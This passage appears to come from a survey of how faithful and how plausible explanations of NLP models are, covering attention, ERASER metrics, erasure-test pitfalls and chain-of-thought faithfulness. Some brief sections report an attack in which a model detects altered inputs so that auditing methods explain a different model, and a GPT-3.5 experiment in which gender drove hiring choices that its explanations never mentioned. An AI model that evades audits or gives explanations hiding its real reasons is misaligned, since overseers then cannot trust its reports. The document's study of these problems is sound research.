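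The two sides also used "plausible" differently, which made their disagreement look larger than it was. Jain and Wallace called alternative weights "equally plausible" explanations, meaning that the weights had an equal claim to be the true account of the output. This was a point about faithfulness and did not depend on what readers found convincing. Wiegreffe and Pinter sometimes used the word in a similar way, but when they discussed what counts as an explanation, they used it for an account that people might accept even if it was unfaithful. They argued that the existence of alternatives does not invalidate such explanations, and that judging them requires human evaluation. This is true, but it does not contradict Jain and Wallace, who had said they were interested in faithful explanations.

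### Attention in current language models

Some later work on recurrent networks was more favourable to attention. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, measured how much information each encoded vector contained about the classifier's output. They tested three types of attention. When they combined a BiLSTM with additive attention, higher weights tended to go to more informative vectors, even after adversarial training. But a vector can contain information that the classifier does not use, so this is weaker evidence of faithfulness than removing the vector and observing the result.

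Transformers compute attention in successive layers and in parallel units called heads, so a researcher who wants one heat-map has to combine many sets of weights. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that the method of combining them can determine the result. Scores from attention rollout, which tracks attention through the layers, were almost uncorrelated with scores from averaging the weights or taking their maximum. Different language models also had similar attention patterns even when removing the same parts of the input affected them differently.

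*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by intervening inside a small transformer trained on a problem in number theory. The model gave the most attention to the inputs for the primes 11 and 13. Activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal numbers and measures the effect on its output, gave a different ranking. The input for 31 had the largest effect despite receiving almost no attention, while the input for 11 was not among the top ten. Attention correctly indicated that primes mattered, but not which ones mattered most.

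In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the average attention that four small language models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24%. Two of the models showed no change in behaviour, one showed early signs of harm, and the fourth showed benefits and harms that roughly cancelled out. They conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behaviour without controlling it. However, they confirmed the increase only for words five tokens apart, while the behavioural results concerned much longer distances.

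*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) found that averaging all the heads gave poor explanations of some language models, partly because many heads attend to seemingly irrelevant words. For example, when one model answered a question about the length of a field goal in a football game, one head attended to the distances mentioned in the text, while two others attended to unrelated passages.

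Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned how much weight to give each attention head. They took 2,000 training examples, removed random parts of each input 32 times, and measured how the probability of the model's response changed. They then fitted a coefficient for each head so that the weighted sum of the heads' attention would predict these changes. On new texts, the method predicted the effects of removing words or sentences about as well as methods that run dozens of removals for every text, and it was much faster.

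Attention weights in transformers can therefore contain useful information about which inputs matter, but researchers need experiments on the model to learn how to interpret it. Even then, the experiments test faithfulness only by measuring how well the scores predict the effect of removing parts of the input. Like other heat-maps, the scores are also limited because they add up separate values for parts of the input that may act together.

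Recent papers still disagree about how to describe the evidence. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recommends using attention maps to form hypotheses and testing them by switching off individual heads. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates attention as failing all three of its scientific standards: falsifiability, reproducibility and predictive power. The verdict on falsifiability goes too far, because "the words with the most attention matter most" is a testable claim, and the 2019 experiments found many cases where it was false.

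Researchers still offer attention as an explanation in practical systems. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a court case and highlights the sentences with the most attention. The paper cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that an explanation need not be the only one, and tests the highlights by removing those sentences and seeing whether the predictions change. This is better evidence than the weights alone. But Serrano and Smith's results show why the test should also remove sentences chosen in other ways, since the highlighted ones may affect the prediction even when others affect it more.

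## Studies that score both properties at once

The attention experiments of 2019 mostly tested only faithfulness. Other researchers scored explanations separately for faithfulness and plausibility, which shows more directly whether the two diverge. They often do, although several of these studies also contain cases in which both scores rise together.

### Attention trained to imitate people

In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) studied classifiers that label one party's feeling about another as positive, negative or neutral. For "I respect my collaborator", the classifier is given "I" as the party with the feeling and "my collaborator" as its target. Annotators had marked the words that express the feeling, here "respect".

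The classifier was a recurrent network with attention. Zhong and colleagues trained one version on the labels alone and another on the labels and the human rationales. For the second version, they divided a total weight of 1 equally among the words the annotator had marked. Training then minimised

classification loss + 0.3 × KL(A ‖ Â),

where A is this human distribution, Â is the classifier's attention, and KL measures the difference between them. The rationales made the classifier more accurate. On MPQA, a collection of texts annotated for opinions, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.7%. On GFBF, whose sentences describe one thing helping or harming another, it rose from 80.4% to 88.7%.

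To measure faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked one word at a time to find the one whose masking lowered the classifier's confidence most. They then went through the words from highest to lowest attention until they reached this target word. They called the number of words examined "probes-needed", and the total attention on the words ranked above the target "mass-needed". For example, if "hurt" is the most influential word in "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", but the attention weights are 0.6 on "Medicare", 0.2 on "will" and 0.1 on "hurt", then probes-needed is 3 and mass-needed is 0.8. With a random order, mass-needed would average about 0.5.

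For MPQA, crowd workers compared heat-maps from the two versions, using only predictions that both got right with more than 50% confidence. In about 700 judgements, the workers preferred the trained attention 34.7% of the time and the untrained attention 18.0% of the time, and the rest were ties. The difference is statistically clear but modest, since the workers found both kinds of heat-map sensible in most cases. Yet the heat-maps they preferred were poor guides to the most influential word. Finding it with the trained attention took 16.98 probes and a mass of 0.688, which is worse than random. Zhong and colleagues give no faithfulness score for the untrained attention on MPQA, so it is unclear whether training made the attention less faithful or just failed to improve it.

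On GFBF, trained attention did well on both tests. The table shows the average number of probes needed to reach a word the annotator had marked, which measured plausibility for this dataset, and the average number needed to reach the most influential word when the prediction was correct.

| Attention | Probes to a human-marked word | Probes to the most influential word |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.00 | 8.46 |
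| Trained with 100 rationales | 1.73 | 2.06 |
| Trained with all rationales | 1.55 | 2.02 |

Zhong and colleagues suspect that rationale length explains the difference between the datasets. Annotators marked fewer than two words on average in GFBF but more than four in MPQA, including phrases such as "dissatisfaction over". The classifier may not need "over", but the training rewards it for attending to the word.

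The faithfulness test may also be less reliable for long rationales because it masks only one word at a time. When several words give the same evidence, a minor word could appear the most influential, and attention that correctly favoured the words giving the evidence would get a bad score. The MPQA result of 16.98 probes is therefore weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it might seem. Removing several words together would reduce this problem.

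### Two sets of scores in ERASER

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark that scores both faithfulness and plausibility. It combines seven datasets with human rationales, including film reviews, fact-checking, reading comprehension, commonsense questions and reports of medical trials. Average input length ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens across the datasets. Annotators don't agree perfectly about which words matter. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on the six datasets where DeYoung and colleagues measured it.

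Their two erasure scores compare the model's confidence in its original label before and after an edit. If x is the full text, r is the highlight, x∖r is the text without the highlight, and m is the confidence, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r).

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without it. It should also have low sufficiency, because the model loses little confidence when it sees only the highlight. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a lower score means that the highlight is more sufficient. Either score can be negative if removing text makes the model more confident.

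Agreement with the human rationale needs no further runs of the model. Precision, P, is the share of highlighted words that the annotator also marked, and recall, R, is the share of the annotator's words that the highlight includes. Token F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Another measure, intersection over union, divides the number of shared words by the number of words in either selection. DeYoung and colleagues count a highlight as matching a human one if this ratio exceeds 0.5.

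Suppose a model's confidence is 0.90 on the full text, 0.35 without the highlight and 0.85 with the highlight alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the highlight does well on erasure. Suppose also that the highlight has four words, the annotator marked five, and only one word is in both. Precision is then 1/4, recall is 1/5 and token F1 is 0.22, so the highlight does badly on agreement. The intersection over union is 1/8, far too low to count as a match.

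The opposite happens when the invented film classifier is given "Lindqvist has made a warm, funny film about a slow summer." An annotator would mark "warm" and "funny", so a highlight of those two words has an F1 of 1. But removing them lowers the confidence only from 94% to 91%, a comprehensiveness of 0.03, and keeping only them lowers it to 62%, a sufficiency of 0.32.

A heat-map has no fixed boundary between important and unimportant words, so DeYoung and colleagues calculated the erasure scores using the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. To measure agreement, they moved a cut-off down the ranking, plotted precision against recall and took the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect. The table gives results for film reviews, multiple-choice commonsense questions (CoS-E), and a task in which the model decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts another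 (e-SNLI).

| Method | Film reviews: agreement | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | CoS-E: agreement | CoS-E: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: agreement | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.585 | 0.124 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

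On film reviews, CoS-E and the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC, agreement with annotators and comprehensiveness ranked attention, gradient and LIME in exactly opposite orders. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence falls when the words an explanation picks out are removed. On CoS-E, LIME had by far the highest comprehensiveness but agreed with the annotators less than random scores did. Someone choosing a method by its agreement with people would have chosen attention, which had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three.

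This pattern did not hold for e-SNLI or the fact-checking dataset FEVER, where LIME led on both scores. Attention again had the best agreement and the worst comprehensiveness on the two datasets with the longest texts, but those results mean little because the models performed poorly there and every comprehensiveness score was below 0.05. Sufficiency also separated the methods less clearly on film reviews, where attention scored 0.097 and LIME 0.093. LIME may have an advantage in an erasure test because it builds its explanations by removing words and observing the output.

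DeYoung and colleagues did not combine the scores into one ranking. They called their table of results a "results board" and wrote that the best way to measure faithfulness was still an open question.

The split between the two properties is smaller in a comparison of more methods. Zaman and Belinkov tested faithfulness with translations and measured plausibility as agreement with the human rationales in e-SNLI. One method, which scores words by the activity of a layer in the network, ranked second of 13 variants on faithfulness (0.70) but scored only 0.44 on plausibility, where the best variants scored 0.65. Zaman and Belinkov concluded that the best methods for the two properties differ, but their most faithful variant scored almost as high on plausibility as the best ones.

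The published averages for explanations of the top prediction imply a rank correlation of about 0.57 across the 13 variants, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Scoring a word by vector length instead of an average usually gave better results on both tests, which seems to account for much of the correlation. The two scores came from different models and datasets, so the correlation is weak evidence of whether a plausible explanation of a particular output is likely to be faithful.

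### Selections that are faithful by design

Some researchers avoid erasure tests by using models that base their labels only on the words they highlight, such as Ju and colleagues' film-review classifier. DeYoung and colleagues considered such highlights inherently faithful and scored only their agreement with human highlights.

Training on human rationales can bring a model's highlights closer to those rationales without changing which words the label can depend on. On e-SNLI, a model that selects words and predicts the label from them alone had a token F1 of 0.379 against human rationales when it learned only from labels. When it also learned from human rationales, its token F1 rose to 0.692, while its task score changed only from 0.903 to 0.917. In both versions, the label could depend only on the selected words, but the highlight does not show why the model selected them.

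Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, applied the idea to whole sentences. Their model used BERT, a language model, to answer a question from each sentence of a document on its own. It then kept the most confident answer and used the sentence that produced it as the explanation. Without training on human rationales, the model was almost as accurate as an ordinary BERT classifier that read the whole document, scoring 90.1% against 90.2% on FEVER and 66.8% against 67.7% on MultiRC.

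The model's chosen sentence belonged to a human rationale 80% of the time on FEVER but only 35% of the time on MultiRC. Every human rationale in MultiRC contains at least two sentences, so one sentence could never match it completely, but this does not explain why the model usually chose a sentence outside the rationale. The MultiRC figure had a standard deviation of 24.5 percentage points across three training runs.

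This is good evidence that faithful explanations can be implausible, because it does not depend on interpreting a drop in confidence. Such explanations are useful because they can reveal when a model relies on shortcuts in the data. MultiRC questions are supposed to require more than one sentence, so a model that does about as well as BERT with only one is probably using such shortcuts.

### Correlations in language models

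A model that has learned a task well might rely on the same words as people, so plausible highlights would also tend to be faithful. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, found some support for this in three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They masked the highlighted words and counted how often the model changed its label.

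At first, the test did not work for some of the models because they gave nearly every input the same label. For Mistral-7B on e-SNLI, even masking the whole input never changed the label. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore trained the models further on each task and repeated the test. In seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, masking the words that people had marked now changed the label more often than masking the words chosen by any explanation method. For Llama-3-8B on e-SNLI, the label changed 51% of the time with the human-marked words masked and 46% with the best method's words masked. By this test, human rationales were therefore the most faithful highlights in most cases, even though the people who marked them knew nothing about the model.

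An average can hide what happens in individual cases. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared the two scores one example at a time, using attention and gradient explanations of three language models on e-SNLI. For plausibility, they calculated the intersection over union between the human rationale and the explanation's top-scoring 20% of words. For faithfulness, they kept only those words and measured how much of the model's original confidence remained. They then did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. The explanation's "win rate" was the percentage of these selections that it beat.

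The correlation between plausibility and win rate was almost zero for all three models and both methods, ranging from −0.018 to 0.033. Explanations that closely matched the human rationale were no more likely to be faithful than those that did not. With 351 to 493 examples in each comparison, Basu and Chakraborty would probably have detected a correlation of 0.14 or more, but they could have missed a smaller one. In another of their experiments, GPT-2 got only 31% to 34% of e-SNLI labels right, about the same as guessing, so there is little reason to expect it to rely on the words that people use to do the task. The two larger models, with 7 billion parameters each, gave the same result.

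In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied forward simulation to explanations in ordinary language, testing whether they let readers predict a model's answers to new questions. GPT-4 said that it might be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. A reader would infer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked whether it is, GPT-4 answered "no". For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about 80% of such inferences were correct on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get half right. This score did not correlate with plausibility, which they defined as people's preference for an explanation based on its factual accuracy and logic. They concluded that training models to produce explanations people approve of might not make the explanations more useful for predicting the models' answers.

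Both scores can still rise together from weaker models to stronger ones. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model labelled a text and then edited it as little as possible to change its own label. The edit served as the explanation because it indicated which words the model supposedly relied on. Faithfulness was the share of edits that changed the label. Plausibility was the share of changes to the text that fell within the human rationale.

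Model size had a rank correlation of 0.87 with faithfulness and 0.78 with plausibility. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model changed its own label about 4% of the time and the largest 89% of the time, while the share of edits within the human rationale rose from 33% to 50%. Kalyvas and colleagues describe faithful explanations as more human-aligned, but they do not report a correlation between the two scores. Larger models could score higher on both even if, within a given model, the more plausible edits were no more faithful. The faithfulness score is also lenient, because it counts any edit that changes the label, even if the replaced words played no part in the original decision.

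The two properties diverged more clearly when the prompt changed. In one condition, the models listed the words that had caused the label, then edited only those words. Compared with the basic prompt, this raised plausibility in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset but faithfulness in only 11. For the three Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters, plausibility rose and faithfulness fell on both datasets. When the 32-billion-parameter model edited film reviews, the share of changes within the human rationale rose from 43% to 60%, but the share of edits that changed its label fell from 92% to 82%. A researcher who judged the two prompts only by plausibility would have chosen the less faithful one.

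## Why a test can refute an explanation method but not certify it

By 2020, researchers had published many negative results about explanation methods. Jacovi and Goldberg cite nine examples, five of them about attention, of papers that try to show a method is unfaithful by finding cases where it goes wrong. Refuting a claim of faithfulness is logically easier than proving it. A claim that a method faithfully explains a classifier of film reviews covers every review that anyone could write, so one wrong explanation refutes it. Unless the model is simple enough to read, a proof would have to cover all possible inputs, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁸ different texts of twelve words.

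If a method passes a test on each of 300 randomly chosen reviews, a researcher can be 95% confident that it would fail on no more than about 1% of similar reviews. But future reviews may not be similar, and a method can pass the test without being faithful.

### A method that passes and explains nothing

Suppose a method highlights the first word of every text and ignores the model. It gives the same explanation for any two models that make the same decisions, and for any two similar inputs with similar outputs, so it satisfies both of the consistency requirements that Jacovi and Goldberg found in the literature. It also scores zero, the best possible result, on Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure of instability. The method is occasionally right, as in "Lindqvist has made a warm, funny film about a slow summer", where the first word mattered most. But in "A dull, lifeless film about a long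 summer", it highlights "A", which has no weight.

The first-word method is a counterexample to a remark by Jacovi and Goldberg. They write that explanations could in theory count as faithful if all possible models that perfectly mimic the original model's decisions also give the same explanations. The method meets this condition for every model, but its explanations contain no information about any of them.

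The first-word method fails the requirement that dissimilar decisions have dissimilar explanations, but it would pass if it highlighted the first word when the label is "positive" and the last word when it is "negative". Its explanations would then vary with the decision, but they would still depend only on the label and not on how the model reached it.

An erasure test would catch both versions, because deleting "A" from the review of the dull film leaves the classifier's output unchanged. Passing a consistency test is therefore weak evidence unless the method also passes tests that a constant explanation would fail. But those tests have their own assumptions, which also limit what a failure can prove.

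### When the assumption is at fault

A faithfulness test predicts a result by assuming both that the method is faithful and that some claim about the model is true. If the result doesn't appear, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the test doesn't show which. With the two sorting programs, for example, a faithful method would fail because the other assumption, that identical outputs imply identical reasoning, is false.

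The same question has come up over chain-of-thought, the intermediate steps a language model writes before answering. In a common test, researchers add a hint about the answer to the prompt and check whether the model's written steps mention it. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting the hint does not by itself prove that the steps are unfaithful, and they recommend using other tests as well. They have a point, since an account can be incomplete without being false. But if the hint changed the answer, steps that omit it leave out the most important cause for a reader who wants to know why the model gave that answer.

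A failed test counts against an explanation method only as strongly as the researcher can defend the assumption behind the test. Some refutations, such as the one from Kindermans and colleagues' test with shifted pixels, leave less room for doubt than others.

### Three experiments on common tests

Ju and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers often overlooked such assumptions. They described three "logic traps" in evaluating heat-maps and ran an experiment on each.

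One mistake is to treat human rationales as the correct answers. Ju and colleagues trained a BERT-based model on RACE, a multiple-choice reading dataset. One example has a document about noisy appliances and building sites, a question about the author's attitude to industry awards, and the options "suspicious", "positive", "enthusiastic" and "indifferent". The model got 65.7% of the questions right. They then replaced every question with an empty string.

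Without the question, the model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time (68.4% when that answer was right and 55.4% when it was wrong). In most of the unchanged cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1. It therefore still got at least 45% right, while guessing among four options would get about 25%. A person would mark the question as essential, so an accurate highlight for this model could look wrong to them.

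Ju and colleagues still give some weight to agreement with people. If a method reproduces human rationales without ever having used them, it may well have got the information from the model. Agreement is therefore some evidence for a method, but disagreement is hardly any evidence against it. The experiment is also limited, because the model may have used the question when it had one and relied on the document and the options when it did not.

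The second trap concerns erasure tests. Ju and colleagues compared three explanation methods on sentences from film reviews. Leave-one-out scores a word by deleting it and recording the change in output. Marg instead replaces the word with likely alternatives that BERT predicts for that position. HEDGE scores groups of words by replacing the rest of the sentence with a blank padding symbol and measuring how strongly the remaining words support a label. Ju and colleagues then varied how the test itself altered the text. Higher scores are better, and the highest in each column is in bold.

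| Method | Important words deleted | Important words replaced with likely alternatives | Unimportant words replaced with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method scored best when the test altered the text the same way the method does. The same three methods scored best on a second measure, which tracks the model's confidence as the test alters more and more words.

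The pattern arises because an erasure test is itself a way of scoring importance. A test that deletes a single word repeats the leave-one-out calculation, so no other method can score higher on it than leave-one-out. Ju and colleagues conclude that these tests measure how similar two explanation methods are rather than how faithful they are, and that researchers should stop using them to compare methods.

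That conclusion is too strong. HEDGE came last whenever the test deleted or replaced important words. It won only after Ju and colleagues designed a test to suit it, which measured whether the important words are enough on their own. When words were replaced, Marg led by only 0.013. Someone who wants to know what happens when words disappear also has a good reason to delete them. But one erasure score, from one way of altering text, does not show that a method is more faithful than the others.

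The third trap is to blame the explanation method when similar texts get different explanations. Ju and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Sinha and colleagues reworded texts without changing the predicted label. They changed fewer than 10% of the words on average, and the correlation between the old and new word rankings fell by more than 20%. They concluded that LIME and integrated gradients were fragile.

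But the model's own reasoning may have changed, as it did when Ju and colleagues reworded film reviews. They found the same when the task was judging whether one sentence implies another. When they replaced 10% or 20% of the words, the average overlap (F1 score) between the words their classifier selected before and after was between 0.37 and 0.52. That classifier was right only about 66% of the time, so its reasoning may have been less stable than a better model's. But a researcher who sees only the explanations cannot tell whether the method or the model is unstable.

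### Text the model has never seen

Erasure can also produce input unlike anything the model was trained on. Deleting "dull" and "lifeless" from the review of the dull film leaves "A, film about a long summer", and a classifier trained on finished reviews has probably never seen anything like it. If its confidence falls, the cause may be the missing words or the broken sentence. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that substituting random words or arbitrary mask symbols has the same defect. In all these cases, the measured effect depends on how the model handles unfamiliar input.

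Ju and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues (2020) that exploits this. The attacker trains a program to recognise altered texts and send them to a different model. LIME and similar methods work by altering texts, so they describe a model that plays no part in decisions about unaltered texts. Ju and colleagues reply that people using an explanation method can also inspect the model's structure, and that the attack fails if they do. This reply helps researchers with full access to the model, but not an outside auditor who can only submit texts and read the answers.

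Some researchers avoid altering the text in this way. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) warns against basing conclusions on inputs unlike the training data and uses activation patching, which changes numbers inside the model. Others replace the erased words with realistic alternatives. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older language model, to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited skills or traits in 85% of cases and age in 62%, but never gender.

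Matton and colleagues then swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same. GPT-3.5 chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender. Both versions of the question are ordinary English, so strange input cannot account for the result. For larger experiments, they use another language model to rewrite the questions, so the results depend on whether that model changes only one thing. *LIBERTy*, a benchmark with data on disease detection, job applications and workplace violence, addresses this by starting from an explicit causal model of how each text arose. When one fact is changed, everything that depends on it is updated before a language model writes the new version.

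Another solution is to make missing words familiar to the model. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs trained a language model called Steerling-8B to restore hidden words in texts. The share of words hidden in each text varied randomly from none to all, so the model saw many incomplete texts during training. To score a word, they hide it and record the change in the model's output. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

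Their definition of faithfulness has two conditions. The alterations must be of a kind that the model saw or prepared for in training, and the explanation must predict their effect closely enough:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ,

where Δ is the observed change in output, Δ̂ is the change that the explanation predicts, and ξ is the largest error allowed. For a single hidden word, the second condition holds automatically, because the word's score is defined as the effect of hiding it. A harder test would hide two words together. If they interact, as "not" and "good" do, their separate scores may not add up to the combined effect. Training on incomplete text therefore removes the problem of strange input but leaves the problem of words that act together.

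### Testing the tests

A researcher can check whether a test measures faithfulness by applying it to explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Such explanations are hard to obtain in ordinary language. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, obtained them by giving two copies of a language model different false beliefs that lead to the same answer.

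Suppose one copy of a model has learned that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy but not to the second. Zaman and Srivastava built four tasks on this principle.

| Task | Question | Facts given to the two copies | Shared answer |
|---|---|---|---|
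| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher / She is a lawyer | No |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what? | Paris is the capital of France / Paris is just a city in France | France |
| Object counting | How many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits? | The grape and kiwifruit are / The countertop and kiwifruit are | 2 |
| Multi-step reasoning | Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar? | Khan had seven children / Khan had eleven children | Yes |

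In the main experiments, they edited the models by placing the new facts in the prompt. They wrote the explanations themselves or generated them automatically, so that each one clearly stated the relevant fact. A metric then scored both explanations in each pair on the same copy of the model. The metric's overall score, called diagnosticity, is the share of pairs in which it rated the faithful explanation higher. Random choice would give about 0.5.

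Five of the metrics apply to chain-of-thought. Early Answering cuts off part of the explanation, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, and Adding Mistakes inserts an error. If the explanation is faithful, all three changes should make the answer less likely, though as implemented here the metrics count a change in either direction. Paraphrasing rewords the explanation, which should leave the answer the same. CC-SHAP uses SHAP scores to check whether the same input words influenced both the answer and the explanation. The table gives the results from the first version of the paper (February 2025), with Qwen-2.5-7B before the slash and Gemma-2-9B after it.

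| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
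| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Only 24 of these 40 scores are above 0.5, many of them barely. Paraphrasing was above 0.5 every time, but the difference was statistically clear in only five of eight cases. No metric clearly beat chance on multi-step reasoning. On fact-checking, Filler Tokens picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen and 28% for Gemma. Using larger models did not reliably improve the scores. When Zaman and Srivastava compared Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, Paraphrasing improved from 0.741 to 0.936 on object counting but fell from 0.711 to 0.396 on analogies.

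They also tested two metrics that give yes-or-no results. One inserts a random word into the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. The other checks whether the explanation helps a second language model predict the answer. Neither scored above 0.08 on any task. The formula counts a tie as a failure, and yes-or-no metrics often tie. Even tossing a separate coin for each explanation would score only 0.25. The low scores therefore show that these metrics usually gave both explanations the same result, not that they rated the unfaithful one higher.

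In the first version, from February, Zaman and Srivastava concluded that all the metrics often failed to beat chance. In the published version, from November 2025, they report more mildly that performance varies across tasks and models, with Filler Tokens best overall. Filler Tokens averaged 0.49 in the February figures, below Paraphrasing at 0.55, so the best metric also changed between versions.

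The known answers are also uncertain. If an edit has worked, the edited model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. This held for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs, perhaps because the models kept relying on familiar facts about capital cities. CC-SHAP's score of 0.939 on analogies may therefore reflect agreement with labels that were often wrong.

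Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of the tests with MEMIT, a technique that edits facts stored in the model's weights. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of fact-checking scores and take this as a sign that the editing method matters little. But the agreement is due to two yes-or-no metrics that scored close to zero both times. Without them, the correlation across the other six scores is about −0.4. Sun is right that labels made in this way hold only for a particular task and intervention.

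Other benchmarks, such as *FaithCoT-Bench*, use expert annotations to label whether a particular chain-of-thought is faithful. This avoids artificial edits, but if the experts judge mainly by reading the text, a metric that agrees with them may be measuring plausibility.

### Models that learn to report their preferences

Another approach is to check whether the metrics agree. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to produce chains-of-thought that scored well on one metric, then measured their scores on the others. If all the metrics measured the same property, training on one should improve scores on the rest.

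Training a model on one of four metrics that alter the written steps improved its scores on the other three in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another. Training on a metric that removes knowledge from the model's weights improved scores on the text-based metrics more often, in 47 of 55 cases. Sun and colleagues conclude that the metrics capture different aspects of faithfulness, and they do not claim to have found the right one. Agreement between metrics would not show that they are right either, since two metrics can give high scores for the same irrelevant feature.

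Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, instead built models with preferences they had chosen. They invented 100 characters and gave each one random weights for five product attributes. Prometheus, for instance, might care strongly about a hotel's noise level and slightly about its age. They trained a language model, Qwen3-32B, to make each character's choices from examples that never stated the weights, then asked it to report the weights.

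Early in training, the model's choices already matched the intended preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report. The correlation between reports and choices, which Atkinson and colleagues call faithfulness, shows only that the reports match behaviour. A model could give the right weights for reasons unrelated to how it makes its choices.

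They therefore looked for a shared cause. For new characters, they made 32 pairs of models. All the models chose well, but only one in each pair reported accurately. They then estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The patterns of contributions to the two tasks had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. When they switched on only the parts most important for one task and tested the model on the other, the accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

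Unlike in the consistency tests, a high score here is good evidence of an accurate report, at least in this setting, while a low score is weak evidence of an inaccurate one. Scores for the inaccurate reporters varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so a similarity of 0.5 would be very unusual among them. Scores for the accurate reporters varied much more, and many were low. However, every accurate reporter came from the later stage of training and every inaccurate one from the earlier stage, so other differences between the stages may have contributed to the result. Nobody knows whether the same pattern would appear with a complicated decision that researchers had not designed.

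### How much faithfulness is enough

Jacovi and Goldberg expected the refutations to continue and thought them unproductive. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so it loses information. They argued that it must therefore depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find. Ju and colleagues later used the same word for a strictly accurate test of heat-maps.

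The argument shows that a short explanation cannot be complete. This is less than Jacovi and Goldberg suggest, because an explanation can leave out detail and still be true. For example, "The director's name outweighed everything else" correctly summarizes many different sums in the film classifier. The argument is a stronger objection to heat-maps, which assign a number to every word as if those numbers accounted for the decision.

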